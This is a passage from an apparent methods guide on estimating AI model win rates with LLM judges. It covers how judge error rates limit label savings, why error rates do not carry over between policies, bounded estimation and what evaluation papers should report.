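| 85% | 1.96 | 49% |
| 90% | 2.78 | 64% |

A judge therefore needs to agree with human labels about 85% of the time to halve the number of labels needed, and it may not be able to. In the DPO study's main comparison, people disagreed with each other so often that no judge could have agreed with a volunteer more than about 77% of the time. At that rate, a judge would have saved at most about 30% of the labels.

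A judge's verdicts can cost more than they save in human labels. A researcher needs about 600 labels to distinguish a human win rate of 54% from 50%. Adding unlimited verdicts from a judge that is right 70% of the time reduces that to about 500. At AlpacaFarm's 2023 prices, the 100 labels saved would have cost $30, the same as 2,500 simulated verdicts, so using more verdicts than that would have lost money.

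Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which GPT-4's original MT-Bench verdicts could reduce the number of human labels needed. This factor was below 2 for all six models, though close to 2 for some. They also showed that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any reduction, because the rate can be no better than chance when people prefer one policy most of the time.

The judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for instance, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Using the judge's confidence instead of just an A or B also helped consistently in a multiple-choice test. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does something similar for preferences, using a few human labels to convert the judge's confidence, along with features such as length, into the probability that a person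 would choose each response. A researcher can use these probabilities instead of the verdicts in prediction-powered inference, preferably with separate labels to fit them.

### Why old error rates don't carry over

Measuring a and b once and reusing them for every new policy would save many labels. It works only if the judge makes the same errors on every policy, and the estimates from Chen and colleagues suggest otherwise. Here a is the chance that the judge picks Claude when people do:

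| Claude Opus 4 against | GPT-4o-mini: a | GPT-4o-mini: b | GPT-5.2: a | GPT-5.2: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Each rate comes from only about 20 to 30 labels, so some of the variation is chance. But correcting with the wrong rates could cause a large error. People preferred Claude to Qwen3 in 45% of comparisons. With the rates in the bottom row, Claude's win rate as judged by GPT-4o-mini would be 62%, and correcting that figure with the rates in the top row would give 84%.

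Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse on questions with known answers. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
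|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Inversion, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

With shared error rates, the inversion made the wrong estimate worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate rates, its intervals were at least about 100 points wide. Only the tuned method got the direction of the lead right, but it overestimated its size.

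Fiedler recommends calculating a + b − 1 for each model and checking whether the two values differ. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for both models, but finding none doesn't show that sharing them is safe. In maths, the models were within 0.3 points of each other and there was no clear difference in a + b − 1, yet the inversion with shared rates gave Qwen a statistically clear lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points.

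Likewise, the DPO paper's human labels can't correct DPO's 61% win rate against human-written summaries, because the labels come from a different comparison. Further training can also change the judge's errors, so labels for one version may not work for the next.

Changing the judge is cheaper, because a researcher can run the new one on comparisons that people have already labelled. The researcher still has to measure the new judge's errors. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges and found a strong length bias in cheap ones but none in the most capable.

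### When the error rates are only roughly known

With 40 labels instead of 200, a and b are very uncertain, and maximum likelihood can give implausible values. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit each rate to a plausible range and then find the most probable win rate within those limits.

The ranges for a and b come from the human labels. Suppose people prefer the policy in 23 of 40 comparisons, and the judge agrees on 17 of those and on 15 of the other 17. If every value of a and b was equally likely beforehand, there is a 75% chance that a lies between 0.62 and 0.82, and a 75% chance that b lies between 0.74 and 0.93. These limits narrow as the number of labels grows.

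The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true rates lie outside them. If the limits stay fixed, this benefit shrinks as more labels are added but the bias remains, so the unrestricted method is better with enough labels. The analysis by Shen and colleagues also implies that when two policies are evenly matched, an error in a harms the estimate about as much as an equal error in b.

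In their tests, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is like having 10% more labels. Dividing the comparisons into groups by the judge's confidence and correcting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The tests used labels for toxic comments and unsafe responses, so the gains for helpfulness could differ.

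### Whose preferences does the correction recover?

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. The corrected win rate therefore estimates the win rate the same kind of annotators would have produced, including the effects of their mistakes and their preference for longer responses.

The corrected win rate also depends on how the researcher combines the labels. Suppose that on every prompt, 58% of people would choose the policy's response. With one annotator per comparison, the human win rate is 58%. With a majority vote of three annotators, it is 0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42, or 62%. Both are valid, but they measure different things, so a win rate corrected with one kind of label can't be compared with one corrected with the other.

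*BayesJudge* estimates the human raters' errors as well as the judge's. It gives each rater a separate table of error rates, and each judge a position bias that changes sign when the two responses swap places. Estimating the raters' errors requires assumptions about how those errors arise, because there are no perfect labels to check against.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for reports on model judges covers the correction and its uncertainty. Together with the choices that change a win rate, it suggests that a paper should state:

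- **The comparison:** the policy, the baseline, the source of the prompts, and the sampling temperature.
- **The judge:** the exact model version, the full judge prompt, the order of the responses, and the rule for ties.
- **The human labels:** who the annotators were, how many judged each comparison, how the researcher combined their choices, and how often they agreed with each other.
- **The labelled subset:** its size, how the researcher selected it, and whether it came from the same two policies as the win rate.
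- **The win rates:** the raw judged rate, the rate from the human labels alone, and the corrected rate with the name of the method.
- **The judge's errors:** a, b and a + b − 1, with intervals. If several policies share a baseline, these figures should appear for each policy.
- **The interval:** which sources of uncertainty it includes. An interval for a corrected rate has to cover the labels as well as the verdicts, and a comparison of two policies should take account of any prompts they share.

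If a + b is close to 1 or differs clearly between policies, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.
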